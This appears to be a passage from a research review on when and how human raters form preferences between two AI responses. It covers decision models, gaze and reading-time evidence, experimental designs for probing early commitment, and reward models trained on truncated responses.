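Researchers could get closer to an answer by pairing the same response B with either a strong or a weak response A of the same length. If raters started skipping B sooner after a strong A, the wording of B couldn't be the reason, and they would probably be comparing as they read. The PreferRead recordings contain the order and timing of every visit, so the same analysis would be possible with new pairs. It still wouldn't show that raters had committed to a preference. Showing that would require changing the ending of B as well. None of the four groups did this or asked people for a preference partway through.

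## Comparing the two responses and committing to one

Psychologists who study simple choices have a mathematical model of how people turn a comparison into a decision, including the point at which they commit. They have mostly tested it on people choosing between snacks or judging pictures, who can take in both options within a second or two. A rater has to read two texts first, so only parts of the model apply.

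### Accumulating evidence up to a threshold

In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects small pieces of evidence about two options and keeps a running total. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* sets out the standard version, in which each step adds a fixed amount and some random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \mu + W$$

The total $x$ starts at 0. Positive values favour one option and negative values the other. The drift $\mu$ is the average evidence per step, which is large when one option is clearly better, and $W$ is the noise. When the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, the person commits to the corresponding option, and later evidence has no effect. People sometimes choose the option they like less because of the noise, and close choices take longer because the drift is smaller.

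The model is closely related to the formula that developers use to train reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which the drift is the difference $r$ between the two options' scores, and the thresholds are $+a$ and $-a$. The probability of choosing the first option and the average decision time are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ar}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[T] = \frac{a \tanh(ar)}{r}$$

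where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. (When $r = 0$, the average time is $a^2$.) The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference multiplied by $2a$. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore compatible with raters who decide in this way, although it ignores how long they take. The table gives some values, with time in arbitrary units.

| Score difference $r$ | Threshold $a$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
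|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% (no better option) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The person in the last row has the same preference as the person in the second row but is more cautious. The more cautious person chooses the better option more often but takes more than three times as long.

A rater with a low threshold could commit early. In the basil example, the incremental rater's leaning was +4 after reading response A. A rater with the same leaning and a threshold of 4 would have chosen A after eight seconds, without reading any of response B. Few raters are likely to be that hasty, but the model allows it because it doesn't require people to examine all the evidence before they decide.

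### Giving more weight to the option in view

People usually look back and forth between options before choosing. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, built a model in which these looks affect the decision. While a person looks at one option, they discount the value of the other by a factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1. When they look at the left-hand option, a step becomes

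$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\,(r_{\text{left}} - \theta\, r_{\text{right}}) + W$$

and when they look at the right-hand one, it becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\,(\theta\, r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + W$$

The constant $d$ sets the overall speed. Suppose both options have a value of 5 and $\theta$ is 0.3. Before multiplying by $d$, the drift is 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 units towards whichever option the person is looking at, so they will tend to choose the one they look at more. In the standard model, the drift would be zero and only noise would settle the choice.

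Gaze matters less when one option is better. With values of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, the drift is 4.1 towards the left option when the person looks left, and 1.5 towards the right option when they look right. On average, the evidence would favour the worse option only if the person spent more than 73% of the time looking at it. The effect of gaze reverses when both options are bad. If both have a value of −5, looking at either one produces a drift of 3.5 towards the other.

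### Whether looking causes a preference or follows it

People tend to look more at an option just before they choose it. Shimojo and colleagues made this pattern well known with an experiment published in 2003, which *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* describes. They showed people pairs of faces or abstract shapes and asked which was more attractive. From about 0.6 seconds before the choice, people looked more and more at the one they would pick, which the researchers called the gaze cascade. They didn't find it when people had to pick the less attractive or the rounder face, so they proposed a feedback loop specific to preferences, in which people look longer at what they like and looking longer makes them like it more.

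Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. According to *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, several studies found the same bias in tasks that did not involve preference, and one found it when people chose the item they did not want. People may look more at whichever option best fits the question they have to answer. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* describes a similar account, in which people spend more effort processing the features that matter for the decision.

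The evidence that attention can affect a choice is better when researchers control attention. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) directed people's attention during visual judgments and shifted their choices as the gaze-weighted model predicts. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, more gaze on an option was associated with a higher chance of choosing it and stronger brain signals of accumulated value. But these results don't show that attention's influence explains most of the link between gaze and choice when people look where they like.

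Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested this using existing data from several experiments in which hungry people rated snacks and then chose between pairs of them. Krajbich had helped create the gaze-weighted model. If that model is right, the last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are attractive, because the drift is 3.5 for two snacks worth 5 but only 0.7 for two worth 1. In four datasets, this relationship was absent or reversed. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they had rated lower will have looked at it for especially long. The researchers found no significant sign of this in any dataset.

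Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the decision. In this model, a person decides, looks at the chosen snack and presses the key a moment later. The model accounts for the gaze cascade and for people's tendency to choose what they looked at last, but it does not fully explain the extra time they spend looking at the chosen option overall. The researchers conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the decision process and a decision already made. This supports de Langis and colleagues' suggestion that some raters who reread their chosen response last were checking a choice they had already made.

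### From AI images to AI responses

The gaze cascade also occurs when people compare AI-generated images. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as each made 60 choices between two images generated for the same prompt. The pairs came from a pool of 150, and people took an average of 11 seconds per choice. Participants divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before they pressed a key to choose. By the time they pressed it, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

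People may already have had a preference during the first ten seconds. The researchers analysed only the last four seconds of each choice, and people can prefer one image while still looking at both. However, the image they looked at first did not predict their choice.

A statistical model using only the last place people looked identified the chosen image 76% of the time. A model using only the other gaze measures was right 68% of the time, which Papadopoulos and colleagues took as evidence that people look more at the chosen image throughout the trial. But these measures still included the last second. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 0.17 seconds longer than the other (2.30 versus 2.13 seconds). If they looked only at the images during the last second, and the share of their gaze on the chosen one rose steadily from 50% to 80%, that second alone would add a difference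 of about 0.3 seconds. If they spent half of that second looking away from both images, the difference would be about 0.15 seconds. The last second could therefore explain most or all of the extra looking time.

Comparing two texts differs from comparing two images in ways that matter for the gaze-weighted model. A person can get a rough idea of both images almost immediately and then go back for details. In this study, people switched between the images about once every three seconds, while raters in PreferRead moved between sections far less often. The model depends on people having some idea of both options, since an option that is out of view still counts, at a discount. A rater reading response A for the first time may know nothing about B, so there is no value to discount.

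A text also presents its evidence in an order its writer chose, and the strength of that evidence changes from sentence to sentence. A constant drift can't represent a response that is helpful for three paragraphs and then recommends something dangerous. Looking time also depends on more than preference, because a long response takes longer to read whether or not the rater likes it. The drift-diffusion model probably fits best when a rater has read both responses, is hesitating between them, and can recall a passage with a quick look.

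### How the first response affects the reading of the second

In the gaze-weighted model, looking at an option changes how much it counts, but a rater's current leaning could also change what the evidence seems to mean. J. Edward Russo and colleagues call this predecisional distortion. In their usual design, people read about two products one attribute at a time. After each attribute, they say which product it favours, how strongly, and which product is ahead overall. A comparison group rates the same attributes under conditions in which neither product can take the lead. If people leaning towards the first product rate an attribute as more favourable to it than the comparison group does, the difference is the distortion.

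Even a small distortion can add up. Suppose a rater has A ahead by 1 point when they start reading response B, which consists of ten neutral sentences. If the rater takes each sentence as favouring A by a tenth of the current lead, the lead grows to 1.1 points after one sentence and to about 2.6 after ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Carlson, Meloy and Russo could shift people's choices between equally attractive brands just by putting one brand's strengths first.

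Russo's participants usually learned about both products together, so they could start to favour one after the first attribute. Raters who read one whole response before the other can't compare the two until they start the second, so any distortion should mostly affect how they read the second. Response B's vague sentences would seem worse after a good response A and better after a poor one. This need not favour response A on average, so it is compatible with de Langis and colleagues' finding that raters had no significant preference for either side. Engel and colleagues found a related effect, coherence shifts, in mock trials, but they measured it after the verdict.

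The first response can also give a rater good reason to judge the second differently. Someone who learns from response A that wet soil can rot basil's roots will rightly think worse of B's advice to water it every day. To separate learning from distortion, researchers would need passages whose quality doesn't depend on the other response. They would also have to rule out a contrast effect, in which an average response seems worse after an excellent one even to a reader who isn't trying to choose between them.

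### The same text, shown gradually or all at once

Raters' choices can also depend on how a response appears on the screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to reuse a stored answer or generate a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds for these prompts, while stored ones usually filled their side of the screen in a fraction of a second.

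Visitors strongly preferred the gradual version. A stored answer won 22% of its 474 decisive votes against a new one. The most direct comparison involves 265 texts that received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also 23 percentage points less likely to call the same text "complete" when it appeared at once, and 7 points more likely to call it "incorrect".

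This is strong evidence that a label can depend on the reading situation as well as the text, and that raters' stated reasons can miss part of what influenced them. The cause of the effect is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that visitors may give a model credit for work they can see, or that they may follow gradual text more easily and skim a block that appears suddenly. Skimming should produce a larger effect for long answers. The estimates rise from 19 points for short answers to 48 for long ones, but a direct test of the trend was not significant. Visitors may also have watched the moving text and hardly looked at the other side, which the study can't rule out because nobody tracked their eyes. That can't be the whole explanation, because stored answers received fewer thumbs-up even when both answers appeared at once.

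Many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and ten prompts supplied 62% of the answers in the random draw. The effect may therefore differ for the longer and more varied responses that paid raters see. Recording whether raters see finished texts or watch them appear is still worthwhile, since this could also change the order in which they read them.

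### What a total time can rule out

Most rating platforms could easily record when a task appears and when the rater submits a choice. The time between them limits how much the rater can have read. In PreferRead, an average prompt and its two responses contain 356 words. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites 200 to 400 words a minute as the typical range for silent reading. At those speeds, reading everything once would take 53 to 107 seconds. A rater who votes after 20 seconds could have read at most about 133 words, so that vote can't rest on a full reading.

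Several groups use time limits to remove careless answers, but some limits are stricter than others. The debate study dropped 29 of its 400 participants because they seemed to read faster than 400 words a minute. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), in which people rated how helpful single responses were, discarded ratings made in less than ten seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 40 words in ten seconds, so this filter catches only people who barely looked at a response of normal length. De Langis and colleagues suggest treating unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor quality. They also suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, which would test directly whether raters had reached them.

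Fast votes seem to be common enough on public websites that researchers check for them. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited visitors to compare models that AI agents had trained, and counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers. This and other checks removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second. The totals don't separate out the votes that failed the time check, so they give only an upper limit on that number.

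In the first round, visitors to the same site passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one of the two answers was off-topic. That suggests they were paying attention, but a person can often recognise an off-topic answer from its first line, so someone could pass every such check without reading the second half of a response.

Paid projects can take far longer. *Modeling human preference* (Butenko) describes one in which experienced raters took an average of 10 to 15 minutes per comparison. They judged each pair on five criteria, checked facts and usually wrote two or three sentences to explain each judgment. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the responses averaged 250 tokens. The prompt and both responses would therefore come to roughly 415 words, which take under two minutes to read once. Most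 of the time must have gone on rereading, checking, deciding, writing and perhaps breaks. The raters had time to change their minds repeatedly, but the average time doesn't show whether they did.

Measured reading time also depends on when the platform starts timing. Visitors to compar:IA typically waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers to finish. If a platform times from the prompt to the vote, a visitor who waits that long and then glances at the answers could appear to have read for half a minute. If it times from when both answers are complete, it leaves out any reading the visitor did as the text appeared.

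### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Researchers have also tried to use decision times to estimate how strongly a rater prefers the chosen response. People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, so decision times could add information that a preference label lacks. In the table of the model's predictions, doubling the score difference from 1.5 to 3 cuts the average decision time by almost half, but raises the chance of choosing the better option only from 95% to 99.8%. A developer would need hundreds of labels to detect that increase reliably.

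The two formulas imply that if the threshold is 1 and choices count as +1 or −1, the score difference equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. For example, a score difference of 1.5 gives an average choice of about 0.905 and an average time of about 0.603, whose ratio is 1.5. Sawarni and colleagues use this relation in a training method that tolerates small errors in the estimated times. The method outperformed training on choices alone in tests with simulated data and image preferences.

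Other papers have used response times for different problems. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses them to help an algorithm learn faster from the comparisons it requests. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them to adapt a reward model to people whose preferences differ from those in its training data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to recover the average preference of a mixed group of anonymous raters, which labels alone may misrepresent.

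All of these methods depend on assumptions that are harder to justify for long texts than for pictures. They rely on decision time, which is the total response time minus the time needed to take in the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in pictures as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. Reading the average PreferRead comparison would take about 89 seconds at 240 words a minute, and almost ten seconds longer for a rater who reads 10% more slowly. The students in He and colleagues' study most often took about six seconds to rate a pair of texts they had already read, so an ordinary difference in reading speed could be larger than the whole decision time.

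Differences in caution cause a similar problem. The careful person in the last row of the table takes more than three times as long as the person in the second row, although their preferences are equally strong. The method for mixed groups can estimate an unknown threshold from the response times, but it assumes everyone has the same one. Zylberberg and colleagues also point out that people choose faster when both snacks are attractive. If the same is true of AI responses, a rater might choose quickly between two excellent answers despite having only a slight preference.

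The best test of the idea on AI responses had discouraging results. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four judgments each from a pool of 227 raters. They used different signals of preference strength to train reward models to treat some preferences as stronger than others, then tested the models on a separate benchmark.

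| Signal of preference strength | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Kaufmann and colleagues found response times no more useful than random numbers, even though they compared times only within the same rater and for texts of similar length. Each rater's times correlated with text length at about 0.47, but with agreement among raters, the stand-in for true preference strength, at only −0.08.

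MultiPref's times include the extra ratings and explanations that raters had to provide, so a simpler task might produce a clearer signal. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) found that on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements one at a time, 24.9% of votes against the majority took longer than ten seconds, compared with 18.1% of votes with it. People may hesitate more over unpopular opinions, but the difference is small even for statements they can read in a few seconds.

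Response time was also a weak guide to confidence in the image study. It distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 58% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". The number of switches between the two images was a better guide, with 66% accuracy. In PreferRead, raters also went back and forth more often on pairs they disagreed about. A record of when a rater moves from one response to the other may therefore be a better guide to uncertainty than the total time.

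### What start and end times leave out

The three hypothetical raters in the basil example formed their preferences at different moments, but their logged start and end times would be the same.

Long comparison times are especially hard to interpret. A rater who takes two minutes may have read both responses carefully and hesitated for half a minute, or may have decided after 15 seconds and spent the rest of the time writing a reason or answering a message. The total also doesn't show which response the rater read first, how the rater divided the time between them, or whether the rater returned to either one.

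A rater may choose quickly because one response is obviously better, or because they commit on little evidence and want to move on to the next task. Training methods that treat fast choices as strong preferences would give extra weight to both, even though a fast choice isn't necessarily a strong preference. A rater who votes 20 seconds after seeing 356 words can't have read them all, but they could have committed at the fifth second or the nineteenth.

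## Asking raters for judgments before they have finished

The direct way to find out when a rater forms a preference is to stop them partway through reading and ask which response they prefer so far. But a rater who has no preference yet may form one in order to answer.

### Showing only the beginning of each response

Speech researchers had a similar problem measuring how much of a word people must hear to recognise it. In *Spoken word recognition processes and the gating paradigm*, Grosjean (1980) played each word repeatedly, letting people hear a little more of it each time. After each fragment, listeners wrote down their guess and how confident they were. Researchers use this method, called gating, to find the isolation point, the earliest point at which a listener guesses correctly and doesn't change the guess after hearing the rest. The isolation point is close to a commitment point,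 except that a preference has no correct answer.

To apply gating to AI responses, a researcher could cut both responses at 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of their length and see how often people's choices match the final label. Each cut needs different raters, because someone who picked A after 10% may stick with A. In later experiments with spoken words, people typically did worse when they heard increasingly long fragments of the same word in a row than when the fragments were grouped by length. One suspected reason is that people repeat their earlier guesses.

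The main threat to this design is that the results may reflect what the text reveals about the final label more than when raters form a preference. A tenth of an average chosen response in PreferRead is about 14 words. If raters who see only those words match the final label 65% of the time, the openings contain some information about the label, but people reading the full responses may still have had no preference at that point. The wording of the question also matters. Raters evaluate what they have read if asked "Which is better so far?" but make a forecast if asked "Which will turn out better?", so a response that starts with useful background could lose on the first question and win on the second.

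How the response is displayed could also affect the answers. A cut response would normally appear all at once, which reduced the votes texts received in the French chatbot arena. Revealing it piece by piece isn't neutral either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted AI text more readily when it appeared word by word than line by line.

No published study appears to have asked people to choose between two AI responses that were both cut short. Researchers have trained models on shortened responses, as in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), but that doesn't show what a rater would have thought of the shortened text.

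The nearest human data come from a different task, judging whether a person or a computer wrote a passage. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), people judged the first 16 tokens, then judged again each time the length doubled, until they had seen all 192. Accuracy rose with length and reached 71.4% among university students who had practised on ten examples together. Untrained online workers stayed at around 50%, which is chance, even with the full passage. With short excerpts, the students mostly erred by taking machine text for human writing. Openings of AI responses may likewise look fine until a flaw appears. However, the students judged the same passage repeatedly, so their early guesses may have influenced the later ones.

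People have also checked cut responses for false claims. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), 258 of the 900 AI answers that people labelled had been cut off at a length limit. The three best AI judges disagreed with the main human annotator on 20–23% of the cut answers and 18–19% of the longer complete ones, so cutting the text seems to have made little difference to agreement beyond the effect of length. But whether a claim is false, unlike which response a rater prefers, usually doesn't depend on how the answer ends.

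### Rating while reading

Raters could also move a slider towards A or B as they read. Translation researchers already use something similar. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), Javorský, Macháček and Bojar had 32 Czech speakers follow German recordings with machine-translated subtitles. The participants pressed one of four buttons to show how satisfied they were, ideally every 5–10 seconds or whenever their opinion changed. The researchers compared these ratings with answers to factual questions and concluded that the ratings were reliable if the participant knew at least some German. Organisers of a 2023 translation competition used the same method, according to *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024).

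Subtitles arrive at known times, but raters read at their own pace and jump around. A researcher would also need to record where each rater is in the text, perhaps by having raters reveal the text with the mouse and enter judgments with keys instead of the slider. Playing the responses as speech would set the same pace for everyone, but it might change their preferences. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had about nine people rate each response as text and about nine others rate it as audio. The two groups favoured the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts.

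A slider left in the middle is also ambiguous. It could mean that the rater considers the responses equal, as an undecided incremental rater would, or that they have no opinion yet, as a holistic rater would. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found no significant difference between people's use of a slider's midpoint and of an "I don't know" button, but the data were too weak to show that people treat the two as equivalent. A separate key for "no opinion yet" would help distinguish the two kinds of rater.

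The biggest drawback of a slider is that raters must give judgments continuously. This puts them in the step-by-step mode, for which the belief-adjustment model predicts recency in short series, and it could turn a holistic rater into an incremental one.

### Interrupting the rater

A researcher can ask less often by interrupting each rater once, at a random moment. The text disappears, the rater chooses A or B, and the text comes back. An advantage over gating is that the rater reads the full responses in the usual way until the interruption.

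However, asking for a judgment partway through may change how raters weigh what they read next. Talluri, Urai and colleagues reanalysed two experiments on this in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021). In one, people saw a sequence of 16 numbers and estimated their average. Halfway through, they either said whether the average so far was above or below 50, or just pressed the space bar. Each person did both kinds of trial, and people gave less weight to the second half of the numbers after making a choice than after only pressing the bar. The other experiment, which used moving dots, produced the same result. An earlier analysis of the same data also found that people gave more weight to later evidence when it agreed with their choice.

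A rating study could use the space bar as a control, asking for a preference at some interruptions and only a key press at others. If the final labels differ between the two, asking for a preference changed the outcome. The researcher should also compare the early answers with labels from uninterrupted raters, since interrupted raters may stand by what they first said. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, explored whether stating an impression of a picture, without choosing anything, could have a similar effect. If it can, asking for a rating instead of a choice wouldn't avoid the problem. In the mock trials by Engel and colleagues, asking people which way they leaned had no significant effect on the outcome, so the effect may depend on the task.

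The control can't show whether a preference existed before the question. A holistic rater who is interrupted could think back over the text and decide that A looks better. That answer might predict the final label quite well, even though the rater had no preference before being asked. Giving raters a "no preference yet" option and timing their answers might help, since someone who already has a preference should be able to report it quickly.

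A rater who gives an early answer also may not have committed to it. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* examined whether people had privately decided before an experimenter stopped them. If they had, the last evidence before the stop should have affected their answers less. All the evidence seemed to matter equally, counting back from the response, which doesn't fit a private early decision. Balsdon and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with striped patches, so even in these simple tasks it is hard to tell whether an interrupted person had already decided.

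### Moving an error instead of asking

A researcher can avoid early questions by changing the text and collecting only the final label. Suppose response B about the wilting basil comes in three versions: one with sound advice throughout, one that starts with the bad advice "Give it a cup of water every day" and one that ends with it. Each rater compares one version with the same response A. If the bad advice reduces B's wins as much at the end as at the beginning, few raters can have committed to a preference before reaching the end.

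If the late error lowers B's win rate less than the early error does, raters may have skipped it, read it after committing to a preference, or given it less weight. Making raters uncover the text with a mouse as they read could identify those who never uncovered the error. Comparing B with a version without the error, which Gardiner's examination experiment lacked, shows how much the late error matters.

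The main threat is that moving an error can change how serious it is. A mistake in the first line of a calculation makes every later line wrong, while the same mistake in the last line affects only the answer. A false statement at the end may contradict something the rater has just read, which could make it easier to notice. The researcher should therefore use errors that don't affect the rest of the text, and have other people check that they seem equally serious in both places.

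### Labels on steps and phrases

Some developers already collect judgments on parts of a response, but they do it to train models rather than to study raters. The best-known example is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in 2023 by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People marked each step of AI-written solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 step labels. Human labelling is expensive, so developers have also looked for automatic substitutes. In *Math-Shepherd*, also from 2023, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if the completions often reach the right answer.

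Other schemes ask raters to mark phrases. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), readers went through a story highlighting words that looked human-written or machine-written, then gave a verdict on the whole story. Translation evaluators mark errors and rate how severe each one is, and a common way to score the translation is to add up the penalties for those errors.

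These labels show that people can judge part of a text when asked, but not that they do so unasked. Raters also don't always agree on such judgments. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) showed students ten-sentence passages, one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing and usually switched to machine writing. After every sentence, the student either continued or ended the round by declaring that sentence machine-written. In 21,646 rounds, students identified the exact sentence where the switch happened 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Agreement between students was 0.25, the same low figure as for overall preferences in PreferRead. Among the best tenth of students, it was 0.40. The two tasks are too different to compare closely, but the results give no sign that judgments about part of a text are more reliable than overall preferences.

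The scoring in this game also gave students a reason to wait. They earned nothing for stopping too early, five points for stopping at the exact sentence, and one point less for each sentence they were late. A rating study that let people stop reading once they had decided would have the same problem, because the payment would influence when they stopped.

None of these projects collected preferences between two responses, so they can't show how well a sum of local labels predicts a preference. Labels that stop at the first mistake would work poorly in such a sum because they leave out everything after it. The subtitle study also gives reason to doubt that local ratings predict overall ones. Javorský and colleagues compared three pairs of screen layouts, and in two pairs the layout with the higher average rating during viewing received the lower overall rating afterwards. The differences were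 not significant, and some layouts had only a few viewings.

Adding up scores for different qualities of a text has a similar limit. In *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated drafts of AI-written reports. The best weighted sum of five automatic scores, including coherence and factual accuracy, had a correlation of 0.58 with these ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The researchers chose the weights using the same ratings, so the fit looks better than it would on new reports.

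### A feasible experiment

Suppose a researcher expects raters who see 10% of each response to match the final label 60% of the time, and raters who see everything to match it 75% of the time. The number of judgments needed at each cut is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of agreement. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

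| Rise in agreement | Independent judgments needed at each cut |
|---|---|
| 60% to 75% | about 150 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |

Judgments of the same pair tend to be similar, as do judgments by the same rater, so it would be safer to double these numbers. To detect the rise from 60% to 75%, a study could use 100 pairs with three raters at each cut, which would give 300 judgments per cut, or 1,200 for all four. This is enough to compare the first cut with the last, but detecting a five-point rise in agreement between the 25% and 50% cuts would take almost ten times as many judgments. An extra cut at 75% might also be useful, since de Langis and colleagues found that raters skip more words near the ends of responses.

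The 75% target is ambitious. In *HREF* (2024), agreement between people who read complete responses ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the task type. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. If the final label came from one rater, agreement might never reach 75%, however much text people saw.

A panel would give a more reliable label than a single rater. Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of text ratings at 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine, where 1 is perfect. They also found that a single rating matched the panel's winner for 76–78% of prompts when an AI model scored the two responses very differently, but for only 49–52% when it scored them about the same. The experiment should therefore use pairs with a clear difference in AI scores and get each final label from nine people who read both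 responses in full. This would add 900 judgments and limit the results to fairly clear pairs. The responses should appear side by side, because Broukhim and colleagues found that people favoured the second of two responses shown in sequence.

Cutting the responses short would show only how well people can predict the label from the opening, so the experiment also needs to test whether raters commit early. Another 300 judgments could come from people who read the same 100 pairs in full, with a serious error added near the end of the winning response. The experiment is large enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60% in the share who choose that response, and a fall of that size would mean that many raters were still open to changing their minds. If the share hardly falls and mouse-reveal reading shows that raters uncovered the error, early commitment becomes a more likely explanation.

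The experiment would need 2,400 judgments, with 240 raters judging ten pairs each. Comparisons in *HREF* took about 180 seconds on average, and raters earned $16 an hour. At those rates, the experiment would take about 120 hours of rating and cost around $1,900, not including the platform's fees or the work of writing the errors.

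## How much of the final label can be predicted from the opening of a response

Several groups have run a version of the cut-response experiment with reward models in place of people. They shorten the responses in a preference dataset, keep the labels for the complete responses, and test how well a model can still learn or predict those labels. Often a model does nearly as well with only the first half of each response. This shows where in the text the predictive information lies, but it doesn't show when raters decide.

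### Training on shortened responses

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of every response in four datasets. They trained a small reward model on each version and tested each model on pairs of complete responses from the RewardBench benchmark. The table shows how often each model scored the better response higher.

| Training data | Complete responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
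|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Removing half the text made the label almost no harder to predict in any of the datasets. AI models wrote most of the responses in the first three, so the researchers added SHP, in which people wrote all the responses, to test whether the pattern came from the way these models write. The result was much the same.

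The totals hide some large changes within categories. *RewardBench* (2024) describes its Chat category as a test of whether a reward model can recognise a thorough and correct answer to an open-ended question. With the Skywork data, Chat accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% when the model trained on half of each response, and to 58.7% when it trained on a third. Reasoning accuracy, which covers code and mathematics, rose from 70.4% to 81.0% at the 40% cut, which hid the loss in Chat. A plain average of the four categories would have fallen slightly at that cut, from 75.9% to about 75.2%, although the reported total rose. Chat accuracy also fell in the other three datasets, by 3 to 13 points at the 25% cut. Perhaps a model can't learn the value of a thorough answer from openings alone.

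With the Skywork data, accuracy in the safety category fell only slightly, from 82.2% with complete responses to 80.3% with the first quarter of each. Many of the preferred responses in that category are refusals, which are usually obvious from the first few words.

Some of the gains are suspiciously large. With the RLHFlow data, cutting the responses in half raised Reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%. If the second halves were just uninformative, removing them shouldn't have helped that much. The model may have learned something misleading from the complete responses, or the results may vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives one score for each condition, so differences of a point or less mean little.

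These tests also don't measure how well an opening predicts a label, because a model could learn from first halves that clear and correct writing tends to win, then apply that standard to the complete responses in the test. In a second experiment, which comes closer, Qi and colleagues trained separate models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with complete responses, 87% with the first 40%, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. With the first 10%, accuracy fell most for instruction following (from 91% to 69%) and truthfulness (from 85% to 64%), perhaps because a response can ignore an instruction or make a false claim at any point. The paper's table refers to evaluation on truncated data, but its text mentions only truncated training sets, so these models may also have been tested on complete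 responses.

### Accuracy half-way through a response

Nikulkov directly measured how well openings predict the preferred response, by comparing two responses' scores at their half-way points. He used the Skywork data and built reward models from seven language models of different sizes. At the half-way point, ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 48–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that he had also trained to predict the final score from each prefix picked it 57.6–88.9% of the time. The best of these was right 93.6% of the time on the full responses, so the second halves added less than five percentage points.

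Ordinary training adjusts only the score at the last token, so these models could do badly half-way even if the openings contained plenty of information about the label. Nikulkov's comparison with another type of reward model supports this explanation. That type adds up a contribution from every token, so its running total is already meaningful half-way through. After training on labels for complete responses, it was right 73.6–79.8% of the time at the half-way point. With the smallest language model and the same kind of data, it was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary model and 63.5% for Nikulkov's own method.

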